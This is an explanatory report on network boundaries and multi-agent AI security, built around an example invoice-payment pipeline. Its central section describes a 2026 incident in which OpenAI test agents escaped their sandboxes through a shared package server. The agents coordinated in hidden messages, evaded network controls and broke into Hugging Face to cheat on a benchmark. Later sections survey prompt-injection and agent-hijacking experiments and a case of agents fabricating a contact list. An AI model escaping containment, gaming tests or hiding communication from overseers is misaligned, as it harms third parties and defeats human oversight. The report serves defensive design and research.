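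Because of the router mistake, the test provides little evidence about the outermost boundary. The models still had to defeat the defences behind it, and they did so by experimenting on the protected services and building their own tools. The lack of defenders limits how widely the result applies more than the router mistake does, because an alert security team could do a great deal in 15 hours. But some real networks give an attacker similar freedom. At the federal agency, CISA's testers had been at work for five months before they told the security team. A designer who expects nobody to be watching at night should not assume that a well-configured network will stop such models until morning.

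### How much weight the successes can bear

The strongest evidence that a boundary stopped an intruder is a log of a refused attempt. Finding no trace of the intruder on the other side is weaker evidence.

| Boundary | What the intruder held | What stopped it | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between Cloudflare's Atlassian software and its other systems | One token, three service accounts and later control of the Atlassian server | Access controls, firewall rules and hardware keys | Fairly strong: logs record failed attempts, and CrowdStrike made its own assessment |
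| Around Okta's Salesforce database | A stolen Drift token | A list of approved network addresses | Fairly strong for those attempts, though only Okta has described its logs |
| Between MITRE's research network and its other systems | Administrator control of the research network's virtual machines | Not specified | Moderate: attempts failed, but the reason is unclear |
| Between Littleton's office and equipment networks | Access to the utility's network for over 300 days | Network segmentation | Weak: a second-hand summary |
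| Between the federal agency's Solaris and Windows systems | Full control of the Solaris systems | Lack of Windows credentials | Strong, but phishing provided another way in |
| Around Zero Energy's research environment | Network access without a login, plus the router mistake | Nothing, for the two newer models | Strong for a network with no active defenders |

These cases cannot give a success rate for segmentation. Outsiders investigated the failures at Equifax and Target because the damage was too great to ignore, whereas Cloudflare, Okta and MITRE wrote up their own intrusions. Companies have a reason to publicise a boundary that held, but may not disclose a failure that the public hasn't noticed. If a boundary stops an intruder at the first machine, the company may never find out. CISA's reports are less affected by this problem, but CISA prepares them with the organisations it tests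 and does not claim that those organisations are typical.

Some of the companies that reported these intrusions also sell the defences they praise. Cloudflare credits its own zero trust products. CrowdStrike's assessment is reassuring because it found nothing that Cloudflare had missed, but Cloudflare had brought CrowdStrike in. Okta used its write-up to promote a login standard it supports, but its central claim is more credible than that might suggest because the control it credits is a feature of Salesforce's product.

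Illumio and Zero Networks both sell segmentation, and each describes the MITRE breach in a way that suits its sales pitch. Illumio's *Learnings from 3 recent cyberattacks point to zero trust segmentation* presents it under the heading "Segmentation stopped lateral movement", while Zero Networks' *MITRE's Post-Breach Blueprint* cites it as a warning about undetected lateral movement. Each description is partly true, because the intruder moved freely inside NERVE but apparently failed to get out.

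The real cases also don't show what would have happened without the boundary. Cloudflare's intruder might have run into another obstacle, or might have been content to read documents for months. To find out, researchers would have to test the same attacker on two versions of the same network, one with the boundary and one without. Ankrah varied the network but mainly measured what it allowed. AISI used a strong attacker but did not try it on a flat version of Zero Energy, so its test cannot show how many hours or dollars the internal divisions added to the attack.

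## The July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI's agents, boundary by boundary

In July 2026, AI agents crossed internal boundaries at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, an isolated computing environment that OpenAI meant to cut off from the internet and from the other agents. But hundreds of agents, with no person directing them, worked together to reach the internet and break into Hugging Face, looking for material that would help them cheat on the test.

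Several overlapping accounts make this the best-documented case of its kind. OpenAI published a technical report on its own failures, and Hugging Face, the victim, published *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, which could redact their text. Their figures are estimates because they relied on AI agents, which they call often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts.

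| Date (2026, UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message for other agents on OpenAI's package server |
| 26 May | Agents first reach the internet through that server |
| 5–6 July | OpenAI finds the server compromised, takes it offline and rebuilds it |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet through the rebuilt server and start a new message board |
| 11 July | Agents enter Hugging Face's production systems |
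| 13 July | Agents carry out the last action that Hugging Face recovered |
| 16 July | Hugging Face, which detected the intrusion earlier that week, discloses it |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to start shutting down the test |
| 20 July | OpenAI blocks the test completely, cuts the agents off from the package server and links them to the Hugging Face breach |

### One package server for every sandbox

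Agents often need to install software to do a task. OpenAI did not want the sandboxes to contact public software sites, so it gave them an internal package server, running Artifactory, that fetched packages for them. Each sandbox had its own boundary, but all of them could use this server. As METR understands it, Artifactory is not designed to keep its users' activity separate.

Agents began communicating through the server almost by accident. On 12 May an agent that lacked a file left a note on the server asking others to upload it. Other agents found notes like this and began writing their own. OpenAI had given them all the same credential for the server, so they did not need to exploit a flaw. When OpenAI rebuilt the server in July, it took that credential away from new workloads. Two days later agents were communicating again by creating folders whose names contained the messages, which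 they could do with the minimal permissions needed to install packages.

METR estimates that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They were a small fraction of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched, but each could build on what the others found. On 10 July, for example, one agent came across 14 Hugging Face users' access tokens in a public dataset and posted them for the rest.

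Many of these agents had tasks that were probably impossible, and looked for another way to get a passing score. No outsider had hijacked the agents. According to OpenAI, no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198.

The package server also provided a route to the internet. On 9 July an agent that had taken control of the virtual machine around its sandbox tried to connect to the internet directly, but OpenAI's network controls blocked it. The agent then exploited flaws in the package server to make it send the request instead, so the server acted as a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler. The request got through because the server needed access to outside sites to do its job.

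Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, an independent investigation based on public traces, found that this access at first let agents load web pages but not send data to them. The agents got around this restriction by chaining together public web services, creating almost a million shortened links. Hugging Face confirmed that the recovered material matched its own findings.

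An agent also replaced a trusted container image (a packaged program ready to run) in the server's cache with its own version. Any sandbox that later requested the trusted image could have received the agent's version. OpenAI found no evidence that any did.

*The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* (Horatau, 2026) calls the shared server bad design and a classic failure of isolation. That criticism of the design is fair, but it understates the ability of the agents, which found several previously unknown flaws in the server. OpenAI could not have patched those flaws in advance, but it could have built the environment so that one flawed server was not enough to let the agents out.

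### Identities that opened Hugging Face's clusters

Hugging Face's servers process the datasets that users upload. Early on 11 July an agent uploaded a dataset that caused one of these servers to return its stored credentials, and later that day agents ran their first commands there. trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* (2026), a practitioner's analysis of Hugging Face's timeline, finds that nearly every later step used a credential the systems were built to accept or a permission they had already granted, rather than another software flaw.

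The servers ran on Kubernetes, software that groups machines, called nodes, into clusters and runs programs on them. Each program in a cluster has its own identity and permissions, which should limit what an attacker gains by taking it over. At Hugging Face, however, a program could obtain its node's credentials from the cloud provider, and the cluster then accepted the agent as the node. The node could request credentials for other services, including a storage driver with permission to start programs anywhere in the cluster. The agents used this permission to start a program with full control of its node, and spread to eleven nodes.

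The agents then read the cluster's stored secrets, including one object that held 136 keys. Delinea's *Every credential was a read* (2026) argues that grouping the keys was a weakness in itself, because one permission check guarded all of them. Delinea has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells tools for managing credentials, but Hugging Face reached a similar view and traced everything the agents did afterwards to that object.

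One of the keys belonged to a connector, an internal service that manages access to the clusters. Hugging Face had used the same connector key across its clusters and given it full administrator rights. The agents used it to gain administrator access to two clusters within one second, and Delinea reports that they reached most of the clusters that accepted it. OpenAI confirms only administrator-level access to one cluster and the creation of a privileged program in another. On either account, the boundary between clusters did not protect against someone who held this key.

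Another of the 136 keys let new devices join Hugging Face's private network. Tailscale (2026), which makes the network software, says the agents used this key to enrol 181 devices over several days. Hugging Face had created the key for machines that run automated software tests, so every enrolled device received the same access as those machines. According to Delinea, that included unrestricted access to the internal networks for testing. As OpenAI describes, the agents also used the private network to get past the restrictions around Hugging Face's source code and downloaded four private repositories.

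The agents also stole a signing key, which a service uses to mark identity tokens as genuine. A stolen token expires, but whoever holds the key can keep making new ones until the services that check them stop trusting it. Delinea, working from Hugging Face's timeline, reports that the agents used forged tokens only to read their own private datasets. OpenAI's later report says an agent used forged tokens to download a 731 MB private file from a user's account. OpenAI had the agents' records, so its version is probably more complete.

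### Which boundaries held

The best evidence again comes from refused attempts. One agent using a node's borrowed credentials could read information about that node, but the cluster refused its requests for wider listings and stored secrets. Those limits would have contained the intrusion much better if other agents had been unable to use a node's identity to obtain the storage driver's credentials.

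A list of permitted web addresses also worked as designed, blocking every early attempt to make Hugging Face's dataset software fetch data from a forbidden address. The agents then had the same software read files on the machine it ran on, which the list did not cover.

The boundary just before production was the clearest success. Agents used a stolen credential to alter one of Hugging Face's private code repositories and propose merging the change. The proposal triggered an automated test that ran some of their code, but the change never reached a released product. trackr.live credits a policy that checked what the build system was about to execute, instead of automatically trusting proposals from a known integration.

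Modal, a cloud company, also appears to have contained the agents. The agents took full control of one customer's container and used it as a base for the attack, but Modal says they did not break out into the platform itself.

Hugging Face's losses could have been much worse, and boundaries only partly explain why they weren't. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company found no tampering with public models or datasets and verified that its published software was clean. The only customer content the agents reached was five datasets of test solutions. But according to Delinea, the agents issued every destructive cloud command in a mode that does not carry it out. Their goal was to pass a test, whereas a ransomware gang with administrator access to the same clusters would have had reason to carry out such commands.

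### Early warnings and a late cut-off

Both companies had warnings. At OpenAI, an internal team saw an agent using the message board in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the research network, and responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and the message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. After the agents' activity crashed the package server on 4 July, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it. They closed the routes they knew about, and security tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI says its incident response leaders had not understood how significant the agents' messages were.

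At Hugging Face, the detection system connected the signals but did not raise the alarm's severity or call the on-call team. The timing also hindered the response, since 7,677 of about 17,600 recovered actions fell on Saturday 11 July, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. The agents went from running commands on one server to administrator-level access across several clusters in less than 13 hours.

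Hugging Face has not published the exact day it detected the intrusion. Its responders closed the entry route, rebuilt the compromised nodes and replaced the stolen credentials. METR found that many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, for reasons it could not determine, so the attack may already have been winding down when the responders acted.

OpenAI did not begin to stop the agents until 19 July, eight days after they entered Hugging Face. An alert about a separate attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure arrived at 12:03 UTC that day, and responders began stopping the test at 17:37. Between those times, agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud credential store and took control of a machine that ran the package server. They had regained administrator access with signing-key material that earlier agents had stolen and left in the server's cache, where any user could read it.

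The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials it had found among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced them, which is how the two companies realised they were investigating the same incident (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). By then OpenAI's responders had disabled 311 repositories that the agents used for messages and deleted 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. OpenAI later removed the package server from the research environment.

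### Implications for the invoice pipeline

Routing every message through the orchestrator cuts the invoice agents' one-way connections from 30 to 10. But if all six agents can read what the others write to a shared package cache or memory store, all 30 connections return, even if each agent runs in its own container. A map of the pipeline therefore has to show each shared service as a connection between every pair of agents that use it, and the service has to restrict what they can pass through it.

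The web researcher needs access to public sites. Limiting it to loading pages will not prevent leaks, because a web address can contain data. A hijacked researcher could send out a supplier's bank details by requesting a page with those details in its address. Never giving the researcher the bank details is safer.

Hugging Face's node credentials show how separate execution roles can fail. If the mail reader runs on a machine whose own cloud role can reach the bank, malicious code in the mail reader may be able to use that role. A right to issue credentials is just as dangerous, because a compromised orchestrator that can request a token for the payer can make payments even if its own role doesn't allow them. A single integration account that connects every agent to the mailbox, the ledger and the bank would repeat the mistake of the shared connector, so each agent needs its own credentials,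 limited to the systems it uses.

The 181 enrolled devices are a reason to apply zero trust to the ledger. It should check which agent sent a request and what the request would do, even when the request comes from the company's private network.

The payer might act only on approvals that carry the reviewer's digital signature. If the reviewer's process can read the signing key, an attacker who compromises that process once can keep approving invoices after the developer restarts the agent. A separate signing service would keep the key out of reach, but trackr.live points out that it must also check what it signs, or an attacker can submit false approvals for signature.

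The policy that kept the agents' code out of Hugging Face's products suggests that the strictest check should come immediately before an action takes effect. In the invoice pipeline, a policy check between the payer and the bank would compare the account number with the company's record for that supplier. It could stop a false payment even if an attacker controlled all six agents, provided none of them could edit the record.

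## How a hijacked agent influences other agents in experiments

OpenAI's agents readily acted on one another's messages in July 2026 because they were all trying to beat the same test. An attacker who hijacks one agent in a company's pipeline usually faces a harder task, since the other agents still follow their operator's instructions. The hijacked agent can influence them only by sending them messages or leaving text where they will read it. Researchers have been testing how much an attacker can achieve this way since 2024.

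### The forms influence takes

The most direct method is an instruction that each agent copies to the next. A hidden line in a supplier's email might tell the mail-reading agent to repeat that line in its summary. The ledger agent then reads the summary and repeats the line again, and so on until it reaches an agent that can act on it. The attack fails if any agent drops the line when rewriting the text.

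The mail reader can forge authority without copying anything, by writing that the reviewer has already approved an invoice. A payer that receives free text has no reliable way to tell this from a real approval. An attacker may not need to hijack an agent at all. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, includes several attacks that intercept or rewrite messages in transit and leave the models at both ends untouched.

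False data is harder to spot because it contains no instruction. If the mail reader changes two digits of an account number, a filter that searches for suspicious commands will find nothing. One experiment in the survey, *Lying with Truths* (2026), found that even individually truthful reports can lead a group of agents to a false conclusion. In the invoice pipeline, a hijacked web researcher might correctly report that a supplier has moved offices, that its old bank branch has closed and that a company with a similar name has opened an account nearby. The reviewer could easily conclude that the new account belongs to the supplier. Another experiment, *Conjunctive Prompt Attacks* (2026), split a harmful prompt into harmless-looking fragments and tested them both separately and together, so it could show that the combination caused the harm.

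Entries in shared memory can outlast a restart of the agent that wrote them. Jing and colleagues describe an attack called Trojan Hippo, in which an attacker poisons memory and later uses it to extract data or take control. Some agents also start helper agents, which may inherit both the poisoned memory and the parent's permissions. Yang and colleagues found that much more research covers how such influence spreads than how to remove it.

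### The first demonstrations, in 2024

The early experiments borrowed their ideas from computer viruses. Morris II, described in a 2024 paper, was named after a worm that spread across the internet in 1988. Morris II used a prompt that an AI email assistant would copy into its outgoing messages, so that other people's assistants would read it and do the same. Another 2024 paper, *Agent Smith*, described how a single image could jailbreak a million agents, with the number affected growing exponentially.

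*Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) applied the idea to agents that work together on a task. Its malicious prompt enters through outside content and copies itself from agent to agent. The paper found multi-agent systems highly susceptible, even when the agents did not share all their communications. This suggests that removing some of the connections between agents is not enough, because an attack needs only one usable path.

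These papers established that text can spread between agents as a virus spreads between computers. But a thief in the invoice pipeline needs to reach only the payer, so spreading widely matters less than it does for a worm. Later experiments focused more on which agent an attacker reaches and what that agent can do.

### Hijacking the orchestrator's plan

In *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) manipulated the information a system uses to coordinate its agents, rather than the agents' ordinary output. An orchestrator decides what to do next by reading the other agents' reports, which include whether a step succeeded and which agent should take over. In the experiments, the user is a victim who asks the system to do something routine, such as open a web page or local file that an attacker has prepared.

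In the invoice pipeline, such an attack would take four steps:

1. The web researcher opens a page that an attacker controls.
2. The page contains text that resembles a status report and names a more powerful agent as the one to continue the job.
3. The researcher includes this text in its report.
4. The orchestrator treats the text as part of the job's progress and assigns the next step to the powerful agent.

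The researcher agent can pass on the attack without disobeying its operator, because its job is to relay what it finds. This helps explain why the attack succeeded where earlier attacks on the same models and frameworks failed. A system could therefore run an attacker's code even if its developer tested each agent separately and found that each one refused harmful instructions.

A 2026 follow-up, which shares three authors with the original, tested defences against these attacks. Yang and colleagues trace one of the follow-up's attack sets, CFH-Hard. Outside content enters the system, and trusted agents relay it until it reaches an agent that can run code or send email. Each step looks valid on its own. Recognising the violation requires knowing where the request began and whose authority it relied on, and agents tend to lose this information when they summarise and delegate.

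### A supervisor and three collaborators

Amazon Bedrock is a cloud service for building groups of agents. Unit 42's *When an Attacker Meets a Group of Agents* describes a test of one such group, a sample application that Amazon provides for teaching. It had a supervisor and three collaborators, which forecast energy use, advised on solar panels and reduced peak demand. All four ran on Amazon's Nova Premier model with the default prompts. Unit 42 switched off Bedrock's protective filters and acted as an ordinary user with access to the chat window.

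The testers first worked out how the application routed requests, then which collaborators existed. The supervisor had instructions not to reveal this, but when they asked for a general description of what the system could do, the answer was detailed enough to infer each collaborator's job. They then got the supervisor to forward their text to a chosen collaborator word for word, because a paraphrase might have spoiled the attack.

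The solar panel agent described its own instructions to the testers, and the peak demand agent described its tools. The most serious result involved the solar panel agent's tool for opening support tickets. The tool was meant for faults the system could not resolve automatically, but the testers got the agent to open a ticket requesting a refund of 20,000 and 1,000 free credits for the attacker. The tool's log confirmed that it ran with the testers' text.

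Unit 42's test shows that a supervisor can pass hostile text to a specialist that the attacker cannot contact directly. It does not directly measure how agents compromise one another, because the attack came from an outside user rather than a hijacked agent. In the invoice pipeline, a hijacked mail reader would be in a better position than that user if the orchestrator trusted other agents more than outside users.

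Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, tested more attack routes, 14 in total, on a six-agent system built to resemble one in real use. Three routes started with a user's input, four with a tool's output, four with a message between agents and three with manipulation of the orchestrator. Attacks through tool output succeeded in 43% of attempts, compared with 31.2% across all routes. If Nandy tried every route equally often, the other ten had an average success rate of about 26%. Four defences together cut the overall success rate to 4.2%.

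The two tests used different kinds of guardrails and got different results. In Nandy's system, four of the six agents (67%) could still be pushed outside their permitted scope in at least one way. The guardrails there were instructions in the agents' own prompts, so an attack that overrides a prompt can override them too. Unit 42 found that Bedrock's filter for prompt attacks, which works separately from the agents' prompts, stopped every attack Unit 42 had demonstrated. However, Unit 42 had developed those attacks with the filter off, and an attacker who knew about the filter would try to reword them.

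### Spread across MCP and A2A

Many companies now connect agents through shared standards. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets an agent use tools and data sources, and Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol (A2A) lets one agent delegate work to another. In a May 2026 preprint, *Protocol Pivoting*, the independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin argued that an attacker can use one protocol to gain powers that only the other provides. Each protocol's security model assumes that the protocol operates alone.

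*Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026), a draft submitted to an internet standards body, describes how an attack can spread from one agent to another. An agent reads content containing a hidden instruction and calls an MCP tool that contacts an internal service. It then delegates a task over A2A to a second agent, which trusts the request as much as it trusts the sender. The second agent then interacts with an outside service under the first agent's identity.

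The first of these steps is well documented. In October, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* that Google, JPMorgan, the software company Weaviate, France's digital directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang had repaired MCP servers after Mohiuddin alerted them. In each case, an agent could give the server a web address or path, and the server would send a request there without checking where it led. Whoever steered the agent could make the server contact internal systems, which made the server another confused deputy. According to Mohiuddin, JPMorgan's server had one tool that checked addresses against an approved list before fetching content and another that fetched anything.

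Google's security advisory credits Mohiuddin and rates the flaw 8.0 out of 10, so at least that case does not depend on his word. But the repairs are evidence only that an agent can misuse a tool's server, not that an attack then spread to a second agent over A2A. Syed's draft calls that spread an area for further analysis and gives no measurements of it.

*Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (2026) argues that earlier analyses found weaknesses in A2A's design but did not show how an attacker could turn them into a complete attack. It builds such an attack, A2A-TIBA, which plants instructions, sends commands and then extracts data. It also cites work by Kim and colleagues in which an outside agent got an internal MCP tool to perform sensitive operations without breaking either protocol's rules or gaining new permissions.

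*Public-Sharing Labels and Verbatim Field Egress in an MCP-to-A2A Agent Configuration* (2026) examines the narrower question of whether an agent copies data from a local MCP tool word for word into a message to a remote agent over A2A. The experiment varies whether the data is labelled public or confidential, and whether the remote agent is approved to receive it. Checking for an exact copy avoids having to judge whether the agent was "persuaded". In the invoice pipeline, the equivalent would be to check whether a supplier's bank details appear in a message to an outside agent.

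### A persuaded agent and a completed theft

Studies often use the term "attack success rate" for different things. Suppose a researcher runs an attack on the invoice pipeline 100 times:

| Event | Runs |
|---|---|
| The ledger clerk accepts a false account number | 60 |
| The payer tries to send money to it | 10 |
| A policy check stops the payment | 8 |
| Money leaves the company | 2 |

The researcher could report a success rate of 60%, 10% or 2%. The 60% reflects how easily the ledger clerk is misled. Another useful measure is the unsafe action rate, the share of forbidden actions attempted in a test that were carried out. Here it is two out of ten, or 20%, which shows how well the last boundary works.

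Yang and colleagues looked closely at 44 works whose main purpose was to evaluate security, and 13 of them calculated an attack success rate. The 13 counted different events in different units, such as messages, agents or whole runs, so their percentages cannot be ranked or averaged. A single end-to-end figure also treats an attack that failed at the first agent the same as one that spread through five and failed at the last, although the difference matters a great deal to someone designing boundaries.

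The experiments above also measure different stages of an attack. *Prompt Infection* mainly concerns how a malicious prompt spreads between agents, which does not by itself cause a financial loss. Triedman and colleagues tested whether malicious code actually ran. Unit 42's log shows that an agent misused a tool to open a fraudulent ticket, but it does not show that anyone paid the refund. A company that requires a person to approve refunds could still have stopped the payment.

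A full record of a run may show that one agent received false information and another later used a tool, without establishing that the first event caused the second. Researchers can test whether it did by replaying the run with the suspect message removed. Of the 44 works, 20 recorded everything that happened, but only one of those mapped which events depended on which.

The experiments also often don't show whether having several agents made things worse. Researchers could have run the same attack on a single agent in 21 of the works, but they did so in only six. Without that comparison, an attack on several agents may have succeeded only because the underlying language model is vulnerable. The alternative to the invoice pipeline is one agent that both reads mail and holds the bank credential. An attacker who hijacked that agent wouldn't need to influence a second one, so dividing the work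 could reduce the risk even though it creates new messages to attack.

Most tests are also simpler than real deployments. All but two of the 44 works kept the same set of agents throughout, and ten used deception games or negotiations. These tests are better evidence of what can happen than of how often it would happen in a company.

### Chains, stars and full connection

Researchers usually compare a few standard arrangements of agents. In a chain, each agent passes work to the next. In a star, every message goes through a central agent. In a fully connected group, each agent can contact any other. Yang and colleagues cite *NetSafe* (2025) as evidence that the arrangement affects how far an attack spreads, and *Topology Matters* (2026) as evidence that it affects how much private information leaks from agents' memories.

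A simple calculation helps explain why. Suppose an attack has to get from a hijacked mail reader to the payer, and each handoff has a 60% chance of passing it on, independently of the others (the 60% is an invented figure). In the chain, the orchestrator only starts the job, and the work then goes from the mail reader to the web researcher, the ledger clerk, the reviewer and the payer.

| Arrangement | Routes from the mail reader to the payer | Chance of reaching the payer |
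|---|---|---|
| Chain | One, with four handoffs | 0.6⁴, or 13% |
| Star | One, with two handoffs | 0.6², or 36% |
| Fully connected | One direct, plus four through one other agent | 1 − 0.4 × 0.64⁴, or 93% |

The last figure would be a little higher if it included longer routes. The chain looks safest only because the attack started at the far end. If the attacker instead hijacks the reviewer, which sits next to the payer in the chain, the chance rises to 60% in the chain and stays at 36% in the star. Two studies that place the attacker differently could therefore rank the same arrangements in opposite orders.

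An attacker who takes over the central agent in a star is one handoff away from every other agent. Yang and colleagues write that central control makes it easier to see what is happening, but a failure at the centre does more damage. Bedrock has a mode in which a router sends simple requests straight to a collaborator, bypassing the supervisor. By adapting their wording, Unit 42's testers reached collaborators both in this mode and when requests went through the supervisor. A map of which agents can contact which others would have shown how the two modes differ, but not that both were open to attack.

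Experiments have not settled which arrangement of agents is best. Researchers who change the arrangement often change other things too, such as the agents' memory, permissions and monitoring. Yang and colleagues conclude that the same design can increase risk in one setting and reduce it in another. *MESA* (2026) offers a more practical approach for a developer with an existing pipeline. It removes or hides individual connections to find which matter most for security.

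### The same model or different ones

The calculation assumed that each agent responds independently. That is doubtful if all of them run on the same model, because text that works on one will probably work on the next. In the extreme case, where the attack works on either every agent or none, the chain's 13% rises to 60% and its extra handoffs provide no protection. All the agents in Unit 42's test shared one model, which is a common choice because it is simpler to run.

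Sharing a model also weakens systems in which agents vote. A classical result in computing guarantees agreement among the honest members of a group if fewer than a third of the members are faulty. Three faulty agents out of seven exceed that limit, and if those three run on the same model, an attacker may need only one successful prompt to compromise them all. Yang and colleagues warn that agreement between agents that share a model, a prompt or a source is weak evidence.

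Using different models is therefore a reasonable precaution, but it does not make agents independent. A reviewer on a second model still reads what the web researcher found, and if a false page fooled the researcher, the reviewer may reach the same wrong answer from the same evidence. The benefit also depends on how the agents are connected, because one resistant model can stop an attack in a chain, but the attacker can go around it in a fully connected group.

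Findings about stronger models are mixed. *The Capability Paradox* (2026) concludes that smarter auditors, the agents that check others' work, can make a multi-agent system less secure. *Smarter Saboteurs, Better Fixers* (2026), which studied agents working in a chain, links greater capability to both more effective sabotage and better repair. The two papers studied different systems, so both may be right. A developer who gives the invoice pipeline's reviewer a stronger model would have to repeat the attack tests, because the upgrade could help either the attacker or the defender.

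## Mapping what each agent can reach and deciding where to divide

A developer can work out what an attacker could reach in a particular pipeline, even though experiments have not settled which arrangement of agents is safest in general. The method is to list the components, draw an arrow wherever one can influence another, follow the arrows from each agent, and remove or restrict the connections that lead somewhere dangerous.

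### Drawing the map

The list should include every agent, tool, data store and credential. For the invoice pipeline, it starts with the six agents, the mailbox, the accounting database, the bank's payment interface, the shared memory store and the single execution role. It should also include less visible components, such as the tool that configures the agents, the machine they run on, the server that supplies their software and any trial version still running.

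An arrow runs from X to Y if someone who controls X can change what Y does. X might send Y a message, write to a store that Y reads, hold a credential that Y accepts, or have the right to edit Y's instructions. The arrow may run in the opposite direction to the request. When the web researcher requests a page, for example, the arrow runs from the page to the researcher, because the page's author can influence what the researcher does.

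Jing and colleagues distinguish five boundaries: between the user and the agent, between the agent and its tools, between the agent's decisions and their execution, between one agent and another, and between the whole system and its environment. This list can serve as a checklist of places to look for arrows.

Paths between agents that run through shared storage are easy to miss because no agent sends another a message. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, describe a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a group chat and files. In mid-2025, while four agents were organising an event, OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet created an empty file whose name suggested it was an export of the list.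 Every agent that came across the file took it as proof that the list existed, and the four spent four days searching for it, although people kept telling them it wasn't real. No attacker was involved, but one could have used the shared files to mislead the agents in the same way.

### Following the arrows

To find an agent's blast radius, the developer marks every component the agent's arrows lead to, then every component those lead to, and continues until there are no new ones to mark. The result is an upper limit, because an attacker might not succeed at every step.

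In the flat design, direct messages and the shared memory store each connect all 30 ordered pairs of agents. The search marks the mailbox, the ledger and the bank whichever agent it starts from.

OpenAI's guide *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) adds a measure that helps decide which arrows matter most. An agent's "maximum completed effect" is the most consequential outcome it can produce before someone or something else has to make an independent decision. For the mail reader in the flat design, this is the largest payment the bank allows, because the shared execution role lets it contact the bank directly and skip the reviewer.

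A map of what each agent can reach cannot show whether an action is part of the agent's task. OpenAI gives the example of an invoice agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The vendor and the amount may both be within the agent's limits, but nobody authorised it to commit the company to a contract. No division between agents would prevent this, because the agent uses only access it is supposed to have.

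### A divided invoice pipeline

The divided design gives each agent its own memory and execution role, and restricts what it may send. This table lists senders on the left and recipients at the top.

| | Orchestrator | Mail reader | Web researcher | Ledger clerk | Reviewer | Payer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Orchestrator** | | Free text | Free text | Free text | Free text | Free text |
| **Mail reader** | Status code | | Typed | Typed | Typed | Nothing |
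| **Web researcher** | Status code | Nothing | | Nothing | Typed | Nothing |
| **Ledger clerk** | Status code | Nothing | Nothing | | Typed | Nothing |
| **Reviewer** | Status code | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | | Typed |
| **Payer** | Status code | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | |

Only the orchestrator sends free text, which reduces the number of pairs that can carry it from 30 to 5. Another six pairs carry typed messages, which have predefined fields and no free text. Five carry status codes, and the remaining 14 carry nothing.

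Status codes, such as "done", "no match" or "needs a person", come from a fixed list. If the list has eight codes, each one carries at most three bits of information (2³ = 8), which is far too little for a hidden instruction. The orchestrator assigns steps by job number and never receives an invoice.

The mail reader sends the invoice details directly to the reviewer as well as to the ledger clerk. If the reviewer received them only through the clerk, a hijacked clerk could alter the invoice and the purchase order so that they matched.

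A search that treats all arrows alike now gives a misleading answer. It finds that each agent still reaches all the others, because every agent can send the orchestrator a code and the orchestrator can write to every agent. The developer therefore needs two searches. The first follows only the arrows that can carry an instruction or direct control, such as free text, shared memory and credentials. The second also follows typed messages, and the developer checks what a false value could do at each point it reaches.

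| Compromised agent | Agents it can instruct | Agents its false values can reach | Outside systems it can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | All five | All five | None directly |
| Mail reader | None | Web researcher, ledger clerk, reviewer, payer | Invoice mailbox |
| Web researcher | None | Reviewer, payer | Public websites |
| Ledger clerk | None | Reviewer, payer | Accounting database |
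| Reviewer | None | Payer | None |
| Payer | None | None | Bank |

A hijacked mail reader can still send false status codes. It could report "done" for an email it never processed, or request human help a hundred times a day. This can make the orchestrator skip, repeat or delay a step, but the mail reader cannot choose the words of the next instruction.

The entries marked "none" also depend on every field being too short to hold a sentence. A field for the supplier's name could hold one, so the mail reader should instead send a supplier number from the company's own list. The drawback is that an invoice from a new supplier has to wait for a person to handle it.

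Typed messages can also make a pipeline more reliable. Reid and colleagues describe a chatbot that asks a booking agent, in plain prose, for a trip to Sydney without giving the departure city or class of travel. The booking agent assumes the traveler is an executive leaving from head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. If the request were a typed form, the booking agent would see that both fields were empty and ask.

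### What still gets through

A false account number still gets through the divided design, because it fits the correct field and contains no instruction.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example of the same limit. An assistant has to find this month's invoices among a set of files and email them to the accounts department. A separate model reads each file and may answer only whether it is an invoice. A malicious file can still trick the model into answering yes, but the attacker could get the same result by supplying a real invoice.

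This standard also makes sense for the invoice pipeline. If the pipeline is divided well, someone who hijacks the mail reader can do little more than a dishonest supplier could by sending a false bill. Companies already have ways to catch false bills, such as comparing the account number with the one on file.

That comparison adds another arrow to the map, however. The ledger clerk writes to the accounting database. If that database also holds the suppliers' approved bank details and the clerk can write to all of it, a hijacked clerk can change the details used in the comparison. The clerk should be able to add invoice entries but only read the bank details.

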